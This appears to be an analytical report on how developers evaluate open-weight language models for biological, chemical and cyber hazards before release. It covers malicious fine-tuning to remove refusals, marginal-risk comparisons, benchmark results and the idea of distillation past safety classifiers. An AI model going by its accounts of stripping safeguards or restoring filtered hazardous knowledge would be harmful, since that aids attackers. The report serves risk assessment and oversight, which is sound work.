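OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews such tests, concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. The published evidence for this amounts to a short argument:

1. Even after malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss-120b scores below o3.
2. o3 is below High.
3. Therefore gpt-oss-120b is below High, even in an attacker's hands.

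The argument works well for cyber. OpenAI judged both o3 and the newer ChatGPT Agent to be far below High in that field. The failures on easy simulated networks independently support this, because a model that can't complete those networks lacks skills it would need to run a whole attack.

In biology, gpt-oss scored below o3 on OpenAI's own tests, if the chart for Tacit Knowledge is right, but the two models tied on SecureBio's question sets. A tie isn't enough to show that gpt-oss is below the High threshold, because o3 itself was probably not far below it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes o3 as close to the threshold because it had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA.

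Nineteen days before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had published its safety report on ChatGPT Agent, a system it treated as High in biology and chemistry. This doesn't contradict the argument, since OpenAI never claimed that o3 was its strongest system. But if OpenAI applied its standard consistently, the High threshold lay somewhere between o3 and ChatGPT Agent. Because the biology comparison doesn't include ChatGPT Agent, readers can't tell how far below High the fine-tuned gpt-oss was.

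The protocol tests provide better support because they don't depend on o3's rating. The fine-tuned model found 28.2% of the errors in ProtocolQA, while the median expert found 42%. It also scored more than ten points below the expert baseline on TroubleshootingBench. Novices are likely to make mistakes in the laboratory, so a model that usually can't identify what went wrong would be of limited use to them. gpt-oss also can't interpret photographs of a failed experiment because it only reads text.

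Saying "even in an attacker's hands" also assumes that no realistic attacker would get much more out of the model than OpenAI did. OpenAI had advantages that few attackers would have, including the training system it uses for its own reasoning models and expert data that a novice could not assemble. It also had many copies of the model answer the same biology question and took the most common answer, but this did not improve the scores.

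Even so, Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated how capable the model could become. Their training sets were fairly small, their harnesses were simple, and restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data might have improved the results. METR adds a case that OpenAI left out of scope, in which a biology start-up retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and publishes it. Someone with bad intentions could then start from a much stronger model. The test estimated the worst case only for 2025, because people can keep improving a downloaded model.

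### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. They saw an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from malicious fine-tuning of o4-mini, a closed model. After receiving their comments, OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss.

The review's recommendations had to concern better elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk and be achievable within 14 business days. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights, and a nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over what METR published.

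METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, because it was the one biology test on which o3 had not beaten the experts. An early version of the test had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI fixed it and ran every model again. OpenAI also added the protocols with deliberate errors to the training data, described the attacker it had in mind, and separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability.

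These changes improved the evidence on the skill that mattered most. Reviewers' comments also led to TroubleshootingBench, whose unpublished protocols are less vulnerable to contamination than ProtocolQA's. OpenAI was still using TroubleshootingBench to evaluate GPT-5.2-Codex that December.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. One request was to use best-of-N scaffolding, which runs several attempts and keeps the best, on all the tests. OpenAI declined because it expected little benefit. It also declined to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria. One reviewer thought the test did not cover real laboratory troubleshooting well enough, but OpenAI argued that removing it would leave a major gap.

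OpenAI reported adopting nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR's table comes to eight. The difference may be the urgent recommendation to publish clear criteria for rating a model High, which METR considers only partly addressed.

OpenAI replied that it reaches its ratings through a holistic process. When METR raised the issue again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not disclose them or explain how it chose them. METR originally described how the paper's treatment of this point changed between drafts. It removed that passage at the request of OpenAI, which considers drafts confidential. METR says the publication review did not change its conclusions.

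The most important unresolved issue is that outsiders cannot see OpenAI's thresholds, so they have to trust its claim that o3 was below High. Setting thresholds in advance is good practice because it stops a company from changing them after seeing the results, but outsiders need to see the thresholds to confirm that this happened.

### Marginal risk

OpenAI's second question, about marginal risk, applies whether or not a model reaches the High threshold. To estimate marginal risk, an evaluator runs the same tests on the new model and the best existing alternatives, then compares their scores. If the new model is no better, releasing it should add little risk, however capable it is. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight than it had for earlier releases because it could not intervene once people had downloaded the weights.

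On the biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat the best open-weight rival by 1.1 points on Tacit Knowledge, 4.4 on ProtocolQA and 7.3 on TroubleshootingBench, but trailed it by 5.3 on Gryphon Free Response. The TroubleshootingBench result is therefore the main evidence that the release added new biological capability. Wallace and colleagues concede that gpt-oss may add a small amount. The ICLR 2026 version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* concludes that the harm is "limited".

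The comparison exaggerates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI gave its own model extra training and web browsing but ran the other open-weight models without either. An attacker could improve those models too. Perplexity Deep Research beat plain DeepSeek R1 by 16 points on WCB, and if it runs on R1, web access probably accounts for much of that gap. If every model had received the same help, gpt-oss's advantage would likely have been even smaller.

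The result also depended on when OpenAI made the comparison. It started with DeepSeek R1-0528 as the main rival, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking when they came out partway through the work. Without Kimi K2, gpt-oss's lead on Tacit Knowledge would have been 7.0 points instead of 1.1. The release of Kimi K2 a few weeks earlier lowered gpt-oss's marginal risk, even though gpt-oss itself had not changed.

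Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor, whereas DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger. A model that matches another model's score but runs on cheaper equipment may give more people the same ability. Wallace and colleagues say they did not measure ease of use.

### Small steps

Each release in a series can pass a marginal-risk test while the total risk keeps rising. Suppose High begins at 100 points on some scale, the best open-weight model has 80, and developers consider a release acceptable if it adds no more than three points. Seven releases of three points each would all pass, but together they would take open-weight models to 101, past the High threshold.

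Wallace and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and later results show that the concern was realistic. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 44.1% on HPCT and 43.0% on MBCT in their comparison. In Reflection AI's tests from November 2026, the best open-weight scores were 61.0% and 59.3%, which is 16 to 17 points higher after little more than a year. The questions and settings may have changed slightly, but both new scores are well above those of o3 and the fine-tuned gpt-oss. In cyber, no model in OpenAI's 2025 tests could complete an attack on even an easy simulated network without help, but a year later Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network.

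The objection to the marginal comparison is about what happens when every developer reasons this way. A defender could reply that withholding gpt-oss would have achieved little, because Kimi K2 would still have been available. That is reasonable for one developer deciding about one model, but it doesn't answer the objection.

Wallace and colleagues propose considering absolute risk as well. OpenAI's question about High does this because its baseline stays at 2021, so small improvements add up. A developer that applied both tests would have to stop at the seventh release in the example, even though that release added only three points.

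This solves the problem only if every capable developer keeps to a similar limit. Once one company publishes weights above the limit, the others can again argue that their releases add almost nothing. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High. They called for research into models that resist harmful fine-tuning and for investment in society's defences against biological and cyber attacks.

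## What did the other developers measure before release?

Few developers of open-weight models have tested them as thoroughly as OpenAI tested gpt-oss. Meta has published detailed hazard scores for a small coding model but compared it only with other open-weight models. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, reported no cyber results for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Two months later it published cyber scores for GLM-5.3 and held back the weights for further checks. The 2025 papers on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 cover general ability and, for R1 and K2, how often the model gives unsafe answers, but none measures how much the model could help an attacker.

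### Meta's Llama models

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two trials with human participants. The cyber trial had 62 Meta volunteers, half of them experienced in offensive security. Everyone attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither the experts nor the novices did significantly better with the model.

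Because everyone used the model in the second challenge, the trial can't separate the model's effect from practice, tiredness or a difference between the two challenges. Practice would normally improve the second result, so the lack of improvement suggests that the model didn't help much. But with only 31 people in each group, Meta could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Meta also let Llama models attack a vulnerable computer on their own. The models found its open network services but never broke in.

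In the chemical and biological trial, pairs of participants had six hours to plan a fictitious attack. Some pairs had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 with web search, a collection of scientific papers and software tools. Experts scored the plans for accuracy, detail and chance of success, and found no significant difference between the two groups. The participants did no laboratory work, and neither trial compared Llama 3 with a closed model.

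Meta disclosed less about Llama 4 in April 2025. Its model card describes expert-designed chemical and biological tests and a set of cyber challenges, and concludes that the models would not plausibly enable a catastrophic cyberattack. It gives no scores for these tests. Meta later published hazard scores for Llama 4 Maverick as a comparison for another model.

### Code World Model

That model was Code World Model (CWM), which has 32 billion parameters and specialises in writing and reasoning about code. Meta released it in September 2025, a few weeks after gpt-oss, but the current version of the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* is dated 11 May 2026. Meta compared CWM with Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b. It argued that publishing the weights was unlikely to add meaningful risk because CWM was no more capable in the hazard domains than models people could already download.

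Meta ran each model with its developer's recommended settings and allowed answers of up to 65,536 tokens. It also tried several system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request) and reported the best results. Meta gave each model ten attempts at each cyber agent task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded, since a real attacker can usually try again.

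| Test | CWM | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 capture-the-flag tasks) | 25.0% | 17.5% | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Meta's private exploit tasks (12) | 8.3% | 8.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| WMDP, cyber questions | 63.6% | 70.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
| WMDP, biology questions | 78.1% | 86.4% | 83.2% | 86.3% |
| WMDP, chemistry questions | 64.6% | 76.5% | 65.9% | 73.3% |
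| VCT (virology, text questions only) | 23.8% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 40.7% |
| HPCT (work with pathogens) | 31.2% | 39.4% | 33.2% | 48.1% |
| MBCT (routine laboratory methods) | 32.7% | 41.8% | 38.5% | 47.4% |
| BioLP-Bench (errors in laboratory protocols) | 17.7% | 15.9% | 12.5% | 25.0% |

The biology results support Meta's argument well. CWM came last on all three SecureBio tests (VCT, HPCT and MBCT), and it scored 17 points below gpt-oss on HPCT, a gap nearly three times the standard error of the difference. CWM still scored about as well as the human experts on these tests, so Meta's argument depends on stronger models already being available.

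Meta also commissioned private tests, which are less vulnerable to contamination. Experts identified the laboratory work that dangerous organisms would require, then wrote questions about harmless organisms with similar properties. In one test, models had to predict, correct or complete steps in a protocol. CWM scored 43.6% and the other three scored between 46% and 51%. The margins of error were almost five points, so this test doesn't separate the models very well.

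The only chemistry test was WMDP, on which Maverick scored highest, at 76.5%. In Reflection AI's November 2026 comparison, the leading open-weight model was 16 months newer than Maverick but scored only 78.2%. There may be little room left for improvement on this test, and Reflection AI's scoring method may also have lowered the newer models' scores.

The cyber evidence is weaker, although cyber is where a strong coding model seems most likely to add risk. CWM solved ten Cybench tasks and gpt-oss solved eleven, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. On the private exploit tasks, every model solved only one or two of the 12. Meta also used ten practice machines from Hack The Box, a training platform for security specialists. No model took full control of any of them, even though Meta described each machine's weaknesses in advance and supplied the correct result whenever a model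 got stuck on a step. Because every model failed almost everything in these last two tests, the results can't show which model is more dangerous.

Meta's harness may have caused some of those failures. It gave the models only a command line and Python, with 15 minutes per attempt. gpt-oss scored 49.5% when CAISI ran Cybench, but 27.5% in Meta's tests with ten chances at every task. Meta noticed that gpt-oss sometimes gave general advice instead of carrying out the attack, and thought this might be a mild form of refusal. But OpenAI had seen no refusals in its own cyber tests of the model, so the tools, prompts or time limit probably explain part of the difference. If the harness lowered all four models' scores equally, the ranking could still be right, but the scores would be poor evidence of what any of the models could do for a determined attacker.

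Meta did not use malicious fine-tuning, the method OpenAI had used to test gpt-oss. Meta assumed that an attacker would not be an expert in developing language models, while OpenAI assumed a much more capable attacker. Meta's assumption is hard to defend for open weights, because one expert can remove a model's refusals and publish the modified model for everyone else. Meta said it planned to explore fine-tuning in future evaluations.

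The omission probably didn't change the conclusion for biology. OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss scored only 5.5 points higher on HPCT and 1.4 points higher on MBCT than the ordinary version did in Meta's tests. CWM would have needed to gain about 17 points on HPCT and about 15 on MBCT to match the ordinary gpt-oss.

Meta didn't compare CWM with any closed models, so its results don't show how far CWM trailed the frontier. OpenAI's o3, released five months earlier, scored 15 to 18 points higher on HPCT and MBCT, but this is only a rough guide because OpenAI and Meta may have used different settings.

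Meta has since published the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which covers chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks for the closed model Muse Spark. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* rates the chemical and biological risk of Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model, as moderate or lower. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reported that Meta had released Glimmer under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and had promised an open version of Muse Spark 1.2. The assessment of the closed model can't be assumed to hold for an open version, because people can run an open version without Meta's safeguards.

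### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a technical report that covered mathematics, coding and general knowledge but included no separate safety evaluation. DeepSeek added one during peer review, and it appeared with the version published in *Nature* that September.

The added tests measure how often R1 gives unsafe answers. DeepSeek used public safety benchmarks, its own questions and jailbreaks, and compared R1 with open-weight and closed models. It rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, similar to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better with DeepSeek's separate filter for risky conversations.

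DeepSeek acknowledges that people could fine-tune the public model to weaken its protections, and that the model's reasoning ability could make a dangerous plan more workable. The second concern is about capability, which a test of unsafe answers doesn't measure.

The hazard scores available for R1 therefore come from other organisations, such as OpenAI in its comparison with gpt-oss.

### Alibaba and Moonshot

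Alibaba's 2025 technical report on Qwen3 contains no evaluation of offensive cyber, biological or chemical capability. Its tests mainly cover general knowledge, mathematics, coding, languages and following instructions. Some of these overlap with the hazard domains, since writing an exploit requires programming and the science questions include biology and chemistry. But a model can do well on these tests and still be poor at finding vulnerabilities or diagnosing a failed experiment.

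Moonshot went a little further in its 2025 report on Kimi K2. It used an automated tool to generate harmful requests, including some about cybercrime and chemical and biological weapons, and to disguise them in various ways. It then compared K2's answers with those of open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Like DeepSeek's safety tests, these tests measured how willing the models were to help.

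Other organisations have since tested newer models from both companies. UK AISI and CAISI measured Kimi K3's cyber ability, and Z.ai ran both K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max on an exploit benchmark when it released GLM-5.3. Outside tests can replace a missing disclosure, but they often come too late to affect the decision to publish the weights. UK AISI and CAISI, for example, published their preliminary K3 results only four days before the weights came out.

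### Z.ai

Z.ai published no cyber results for GLM-5.2, which was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. CAISI notes that the company also reported nothing on safeguards or on agent security, which includes resistance to attempts to hijack the model. *GLM 5.2 FP8*, a copy of the model card, includes results on long programming tasks and software tool use.

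Z.ai changed its approach with GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August. The model card includes three cyber benchmarks, CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. CyberGym tests whether a model can find and confirm vulnerabilities in source code, while ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether it can turn vulnerabilities into working attacks. The ExploitGym figures below are the number of tasks solved out of 869, with a limit of two or six hours per task.

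| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym, 2 hours | ExploitGym, 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 84.5% | 54.4% | 105 | 130 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 77.2% | 24.4% | 29 | 39 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 80.0% | 32.2% | 36 | 70 |
| Claude Mythos 5 (restricted) | 83.8% | 78.0% | 181 | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% | 216 | 293 |

Sources differ on which Claude model is in this comparison. Z.ai's card lists the figures under Claude Fable 5, but Baptista and Chen of Reuters attribute them to Mythos 5, as does KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. The difference matters because Fable 5 belongs to the public frontier and Mythos 5 to the restricted one.

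GLM-5.3 ranked first on CyberGym, but its 0.7-point lead could easily be chance, because a score near 84% on 1,507 tasks has a standard error of about 0.9 points. On ExploitBench, it trailed both closed models by more than 20 points, and on ExploitGym it solved about half as many tasks as Mythos 5. According to KrASIA, Z.ai acknowledged that the model was better at finding and verifying flaws than at exploiting them.

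Z.ai's scoring rules affect the comparisons too. For ExploitBench, it combined everything a model achieved on a task across three versions of the test, which gives a higher score than averaging the three results. This may help explain why GLM-5.2 scores 24.4% in Z.ai's results but 21.4% in CAISI's evaluation. Z.ai describes its ExploitBench settings only for GLM-5.3, so it may have taken the other models' scores from elsewhere.

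For ExploitGym, Z.ai adjusted the time limits to reflect how quickly commercial services run each model. It assumed 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. At those speeds, ignoring the time spent running tools, K3 would need almost six hours to produce the roughly 828,000 tokens that GLM-5.3 could produce in two. With those time limits, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks and K3 completed 70. That is a ratio of 1.5, compared with almost three when both models have two hours.

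The most important result for pre-release testing is the improvement over GLM-5.2. Both models have the same base model, and Z.ai attributes all the gains to further training. That training more than doubled the ExploitBench score and more than tripled the number of ExploitGym tasks solved in six hours. OpenAI, by contrast, had found almost no benefit from training gpt-oss for cyber. Z.ai's much larger model and more varied set of long tasks may explain the difference.

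Few attackers could repeat Z.ai's work. But GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, and its scores at release greatly understated how capable a skilled developer could make it two months later. Meta's decision not to fine-tune CWM therefore looks more important in cyber than in biology.

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai meant to train GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, but the model's ability to exploit them also grew more than its designers intended. A developer that tests only for the skills it meant to teach could miss an increase like this.

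### The two-week delay

Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks to run security checks and strengthen its safeguards. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) quotes the company's warning of "clear dual-use risks" and its plan to let selected security partners test the model first.

Accounts differ on who else could use GLM-5.3 in the meantime. Axios reported that only selected partners had access, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscription and API prices. According to KrASIA, Z.ai restricted the most sensitive cyber functions to partners and verified users, so paying customers could apparently use the rest of the model.

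Z.ai also presented the release as helping defenders. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company published a record of 2,436 vulnerabilities its models had found in 269 open-source projects. The two-week delay gave partners some time to look for more, but little time to find a flaw, write a fix and get users to install it. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave defenders much longer. Fasano and colleagues say defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable model.

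OpenAI and Anthropic can restrict their most sensitive cyber functions for as long as they choose, but Z.ai's restrictions could last only until it published the model's weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not then control how people modified or used the model. Its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, later showed 410,074 downloads in a month. By then users had posted three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones.

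The delay was still an improvement on GLM-5.2's release. It gave outsiders a warning, some cyber scores and a chance to test the model before its weights were published, which can't be undone. But the published scores covered only cyber, not biology, chemistry or safeguards. Even a good result from the security partners would not have shown whether the model could help with a pathogen.

### How comparators limit the conclusions

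The table below shows what each developer disclosed about the hazard domains. "Unsafe answers" means the developer tested whether the model would comply with harmful requests but did not measure its underlying capability.

| Release | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber | Comparators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | Human trial | Human trial | Human trial and automated attacks | Mainly people without the model |
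| Llama 4 (Meta) | Summary without scores | Summary without scores | Summary without scores | Unnamed peer models in cyber |
| Code World Model (Meta) | Scores | One question set | Scores | Open-weight |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Unsafe answers | Unsafe answers | Unsafe answers | Open-weight and closed |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | None | None | None | None |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | Unsafe answers | Unsafe answers | Unsafe answers | Open-weight |
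| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | None | None | Scores | Open-weight and closed |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Scores after malicious fine-tuning | Biology tests used as a proxy | Scores after malicious fine-tuning | Open-weight and closed |
| Beam (Reflection AI) | Scores and human trial | One question set | Own tests and an outside test | Open-weight |

Comparing a new model with open-weight models can show whether its release adds to what people can already download, but measuring its gap to the frontier requires a comparison with closed models. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 22 points above the open-weight Kimi K3 and 22 points below the closed GPT-5.6 Sol. If Z.ai had compared it only with Sol, GLM-5.3 would have looked weak, and readers could have missed the large increase in freely available capability.

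Meta argued that CWM did not exceed existing open-weight models. That argument would also have failed for GLM-5.3. Z.ai's case for publishing GLM-5.3 depended on the benefits to defenders and the precautions taken during the delay.

An argument based on comparison with other open-weight models also depends on which models the developer chooses. Without gpt-oss in Meta's comparison, CWM would have had the highest score on BioLP-Bench and tied for first on Cybench. The release of gpt-oss made CWM easier to justify, just as Kimi K2 had done for gpt-oss. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the safety policies of 12 companies and found that several measure risk relative to competitors. They warn that this could allow standards to weaken across the industry.

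Closed models are harder to include in biology comparisons because they may refuse the questions and their developers control the safeguards. OpenAI avoided this problem by comparing gpt-oss with its own o3, which it could train not to refuse. Meta and Reflection AI couldn't do this with their competitors' models. They could still have cited published scores for closed models on the same tests, as long as they explained the differences in settings and refusals. That would have given readers at least a rough estimate of the gap when the weights came out.

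## Why do general and hazard-domain results come apart?

In CAISI's April 2026 tests, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro almost matched the best closed model in one subject and trailed it badly in another. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Domain | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Gap | Public tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive | Cyber | 32% | 71% | 39 | Yes |
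| PortBench | Software engineering | 44% | 78% | 34 | No |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 79% | 33 | No |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 81% | 7 | Yes |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 96% | 6 | Yes |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 79% | 5 | Yes |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 100% | 3 | Yes |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 99% | 3 | Yes |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0 | Yes |

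CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive on V4 Pro and used its statistical model to estimate a score of 32% on the full benchmark. That estimate could be off by several points, but an error of 39 points is very unlikely.

V4 Pro was furthest behind in hacking, but it was almost as far behind in rewriting programs and solving abstract puzzles, which are harmless. At least part of the cause therefore has nothing to do with hazards. Biology and chemistry have no comparable set of scores, so most of the evidence about causes comes from cyber.

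### Tests that are too easy

Some general benchmarks no longer separate strong models from weaker ones. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on PUMaC 2024, a set of 55 high-school competition problems, but GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap closed model, scored 93%. CAISI puts GPT-5.4 mini's overall ability 511 points below GPT-5.5's, which makes GPT-5.5's odds of solving a typical task about 19 times higher. A test that separates two such different models by only three points can't show whether V4 Pro has caught up.

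GPT-5.4 mini's other scores also resemble V4 Pro's. It scored 87% on GPQA-Diamond, but only 32% on CTF-Archive and 41% on PortBench. So a closed model can also look strong in science and weak in hacking, and any model somewhat below the frontier might show the same pattern on these tests.

GPQA-Diamond scores also understate the difference between the models. In CAISI's more precise figures, V4 Pro got 9.6% of the questions wrong and GPT-5.5 got 4.5%, so GPT-5.5's odds of a right answer were a little over twice as high. On CTF-Archive, its odds were about five times as high. The GPQA-Diamond ratio is very uncertain, though, because both models made so few mistakes. CAISI's margins of error are consistent with anything from no difference to a factor of about five.

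Easy tests are only part of the explanation. FrontierScience leaves more room for improvement, since even Mythos Preview scored only 83%. Yet GPT-5.5's odds of a right answer there were only about 1.4 times V4 Pro's, so V4 Pro seems closer to the frontier in science than in hacking.

### Faster progress in cyber

Closed models have recently advanced faster in cyber than in science. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 46% on the cyber benchmark CTF-Archive, and GPT-5.5 scored 71% 11 weeks later. On FrontierScience, the score rose only from 72% to 79% between the same two models. An open-weight model that is the same number of months behind in both subjects will therefore trail by many more points in cyber.

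Opus and GPT come from different companies, so some of that contrast may reflect what each company's models do best. But Epoch AI found the same pattern in a broader comparison that combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, with Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend.

Models are improving quickly at cyber tasks, so a large score gap there can correspond to a short lag. V4 Pro had its largest score gap in cyber, but AISI found it five months behind on short cyber tasks, while CAISI found it eight months behind overall.

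### Why Epoch AI and CAISI disagree

Evaluators disagree on whether open-weight models lag more in cyber or overall. Epoch AI reports a lag of four months overall and six to seven months in cyber. CAISI found a smaller lag in cyber for GLM-5.2, which performed like a closed model from December 2025 overall but like one from February 2026 in cyber.

Part of the disagreement arises because Epoch AI used different counting rules for its two figures. The general figure is an average over several months, while Barry's cyber estimate is for a single date. Epoch AI also has a stricter rule, which compares central scores and raises the general figure to six months. If Barry's estimate also compares central scores, most of the difference disappears.

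The two organisations also used different mixes of tests. CAISI's overall score for GLM-5.2 includes the private benchmark PortBench, on which the model did badly, but both of CAISI's current cyber benchmarks are public. Epoch AI's general index relies mainly on public results. If open-weight models look better on public tests than on private ones, CAISI's mix would lengthen its estimate of the general lag relative to its estimate of the cyber lag, and Epoch AI's mix would shorten its estimate of the general lag.

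The measured cyber lag also depends on the choice of tests, because open-weight models are weaker at some kinds of hacking than others. Epoch AI's cyber benchmarks mostly measure how well a model builds exploits. GLM-5.2 trailed Claude Opus 4.8 by 17 points on ExploitBench but only 9 on CTF-Archive, which covers a wider range of skills. An index with more exploit tests will therefore tend to show a longer lag.

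These explanations are inferences from the published methods. Testing them would require applying both methods to the same models and the same scores.

The difference between general and hazard-domain results may also depend on which developer's model is compared. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises a study that estimated the length of hacking task, in human working time, that each model completes half the time. On this measure, Z.ai's GLM-5, released in February 2026, trailed closed models by 5.7 months. On Epoch AI's general index, its central score was slightly below that of OpenAI's o3, which was almost ten months older. The margins of error are wide and the counting rules differ, but the shorter lag in cyber agrees with CAISI's finding that a GLM model was relatively strong in that domain.

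Kimi K3 has the opposite profile. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it came within a few points of strong closed models on the Intelligence Index, a general measure. But UK AISI and CAISI found it far below the leading closed models at developing exploits. They based their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, so the estimate may exaggerate the weakness. Still, an evaluator who tested only K3 could reasonably reach a different conclusion from one who tested only GLM-5.2.

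### Weakness on long tasks

Most general benchmarks consist of short questions, while a realistic attack requires a long series of actions. Over such a series, a small difference in reliability grows into a large difference in results. In AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and the leading American models step 28.5.

Suppose every step is equally hard and the first failure ends the attempt. If a model completes each step with probability q, the average number of steps it completes is

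q + q² + … + q³² = q(1 − q³²) / (1 − q)

Solving for q gives about 92% for GLM-5.2, 96% for K3 and just over 99% for the American models. GLM-5.2 would trail the American models by only about seven points on a test of single steps, but its chance of finishing the whole attack would be about 8%, compared with 80% for the American models. These figures are illustrative because real steps vary in difficulty.

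AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. Irregular's description of Kimi K3 suggests persistence matters. K3 kept track of the state of its attack, interpreted tool results correctly and recovered from failed approaches, whereas GLM-5.2 often stopped after an early stage. A good test would be to start GLM-5.2 afresh at the point where it usually stalls. If it then succeeded, the problem would be long-term planning.

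Difficulty with long tasks can't explain all of V4 Pro's results. The model did poorly on ARC-AGI-2, a set of self-contained puzzles, and fairly well on SWE-bench Verified, which requires using tools to work in a real software repository. Its weak PortBench result fits the explanation better.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could produce a model that is strong in general but weak in cyber. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's safety classifiers block advanced requests about offensive hacking, so a data set built from Claude's answers would contain little such material. K3 could then learn Claude's programming and general knowledge but not its most dangerous skills.

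The Decoder sees the K3 results from UK AISI and CAISI as evidence that K3 learned from closed models but missed the cyber abilities that their safeguards normally block, since the institutes tested the closed models with those safeguards switched off. But the results only show that K3 trails in cyber, which could also be because closed models improved faster. Nobody has shown what K3 learned from Claude, if anything.

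Distillation might also explain the opposite result, a narrow gap. Researchers at Graphistry found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at investigating security incidents, and suggested that it might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Both explanations could be right if classifiers block requests for help with attacks but allow defensive work. But because distillation could explain either a wide gap or a narrow one, testing it requires direct evidence about the training data.

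The biology results give a modest reason to doubt that blocked answers are the main problem. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of SecureBio's questions on routine laboratory methods, yet Kimi K3 does about as well on them as the leading closed models. However, K3 may have learned the methods from textbooks or from models that refuse less.

### Filtered training data

A developer can also deliberately make a model weaker in hazardous domains than in general by removing dangerous material from its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with documents on hazardous biology removed from the data for some of them. The filtered models knew much less about that subject but performed about as well in general. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens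 of further training.

The experiment is a limited guide to the present gap. Its models were tiny by 2026 standards, and a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. An attacker with a search tool might therefore recover part of what the filter removed.

OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from the training data for gpt-oss, but there is little sign that this left it behind other open-weight models. In Meta's comparison, it beat the other three on laboratory work with pathogens. It might have scored higher without the filter, but OpenAI published no unfiltered version. OpenAI reused filters it had built for GPT-4o, a closed model, so filtering may lower the scores of both open and closed models.

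Filtering of training data is a less likely explanation in cyber. Rare facts about a pathogen may appear in a limited set of documents, but hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming and knowledge of how computers work. A filter broad enough to prevent hacking might also ruin the model's ability to program.

### Training for cyber

Developers can also narrow the cyber gap by training for it, and GLM-5.3 is the clearest example. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model tied with Kimi K3 at 60 points on the Intelligence Index, which measures general ability, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 61 and Claude Opus 5 at 63. But on ExploitBench, which measures hacking ability, GLM-5.3 scored 54% in Z.ai's tests, compared with 32% for K3.

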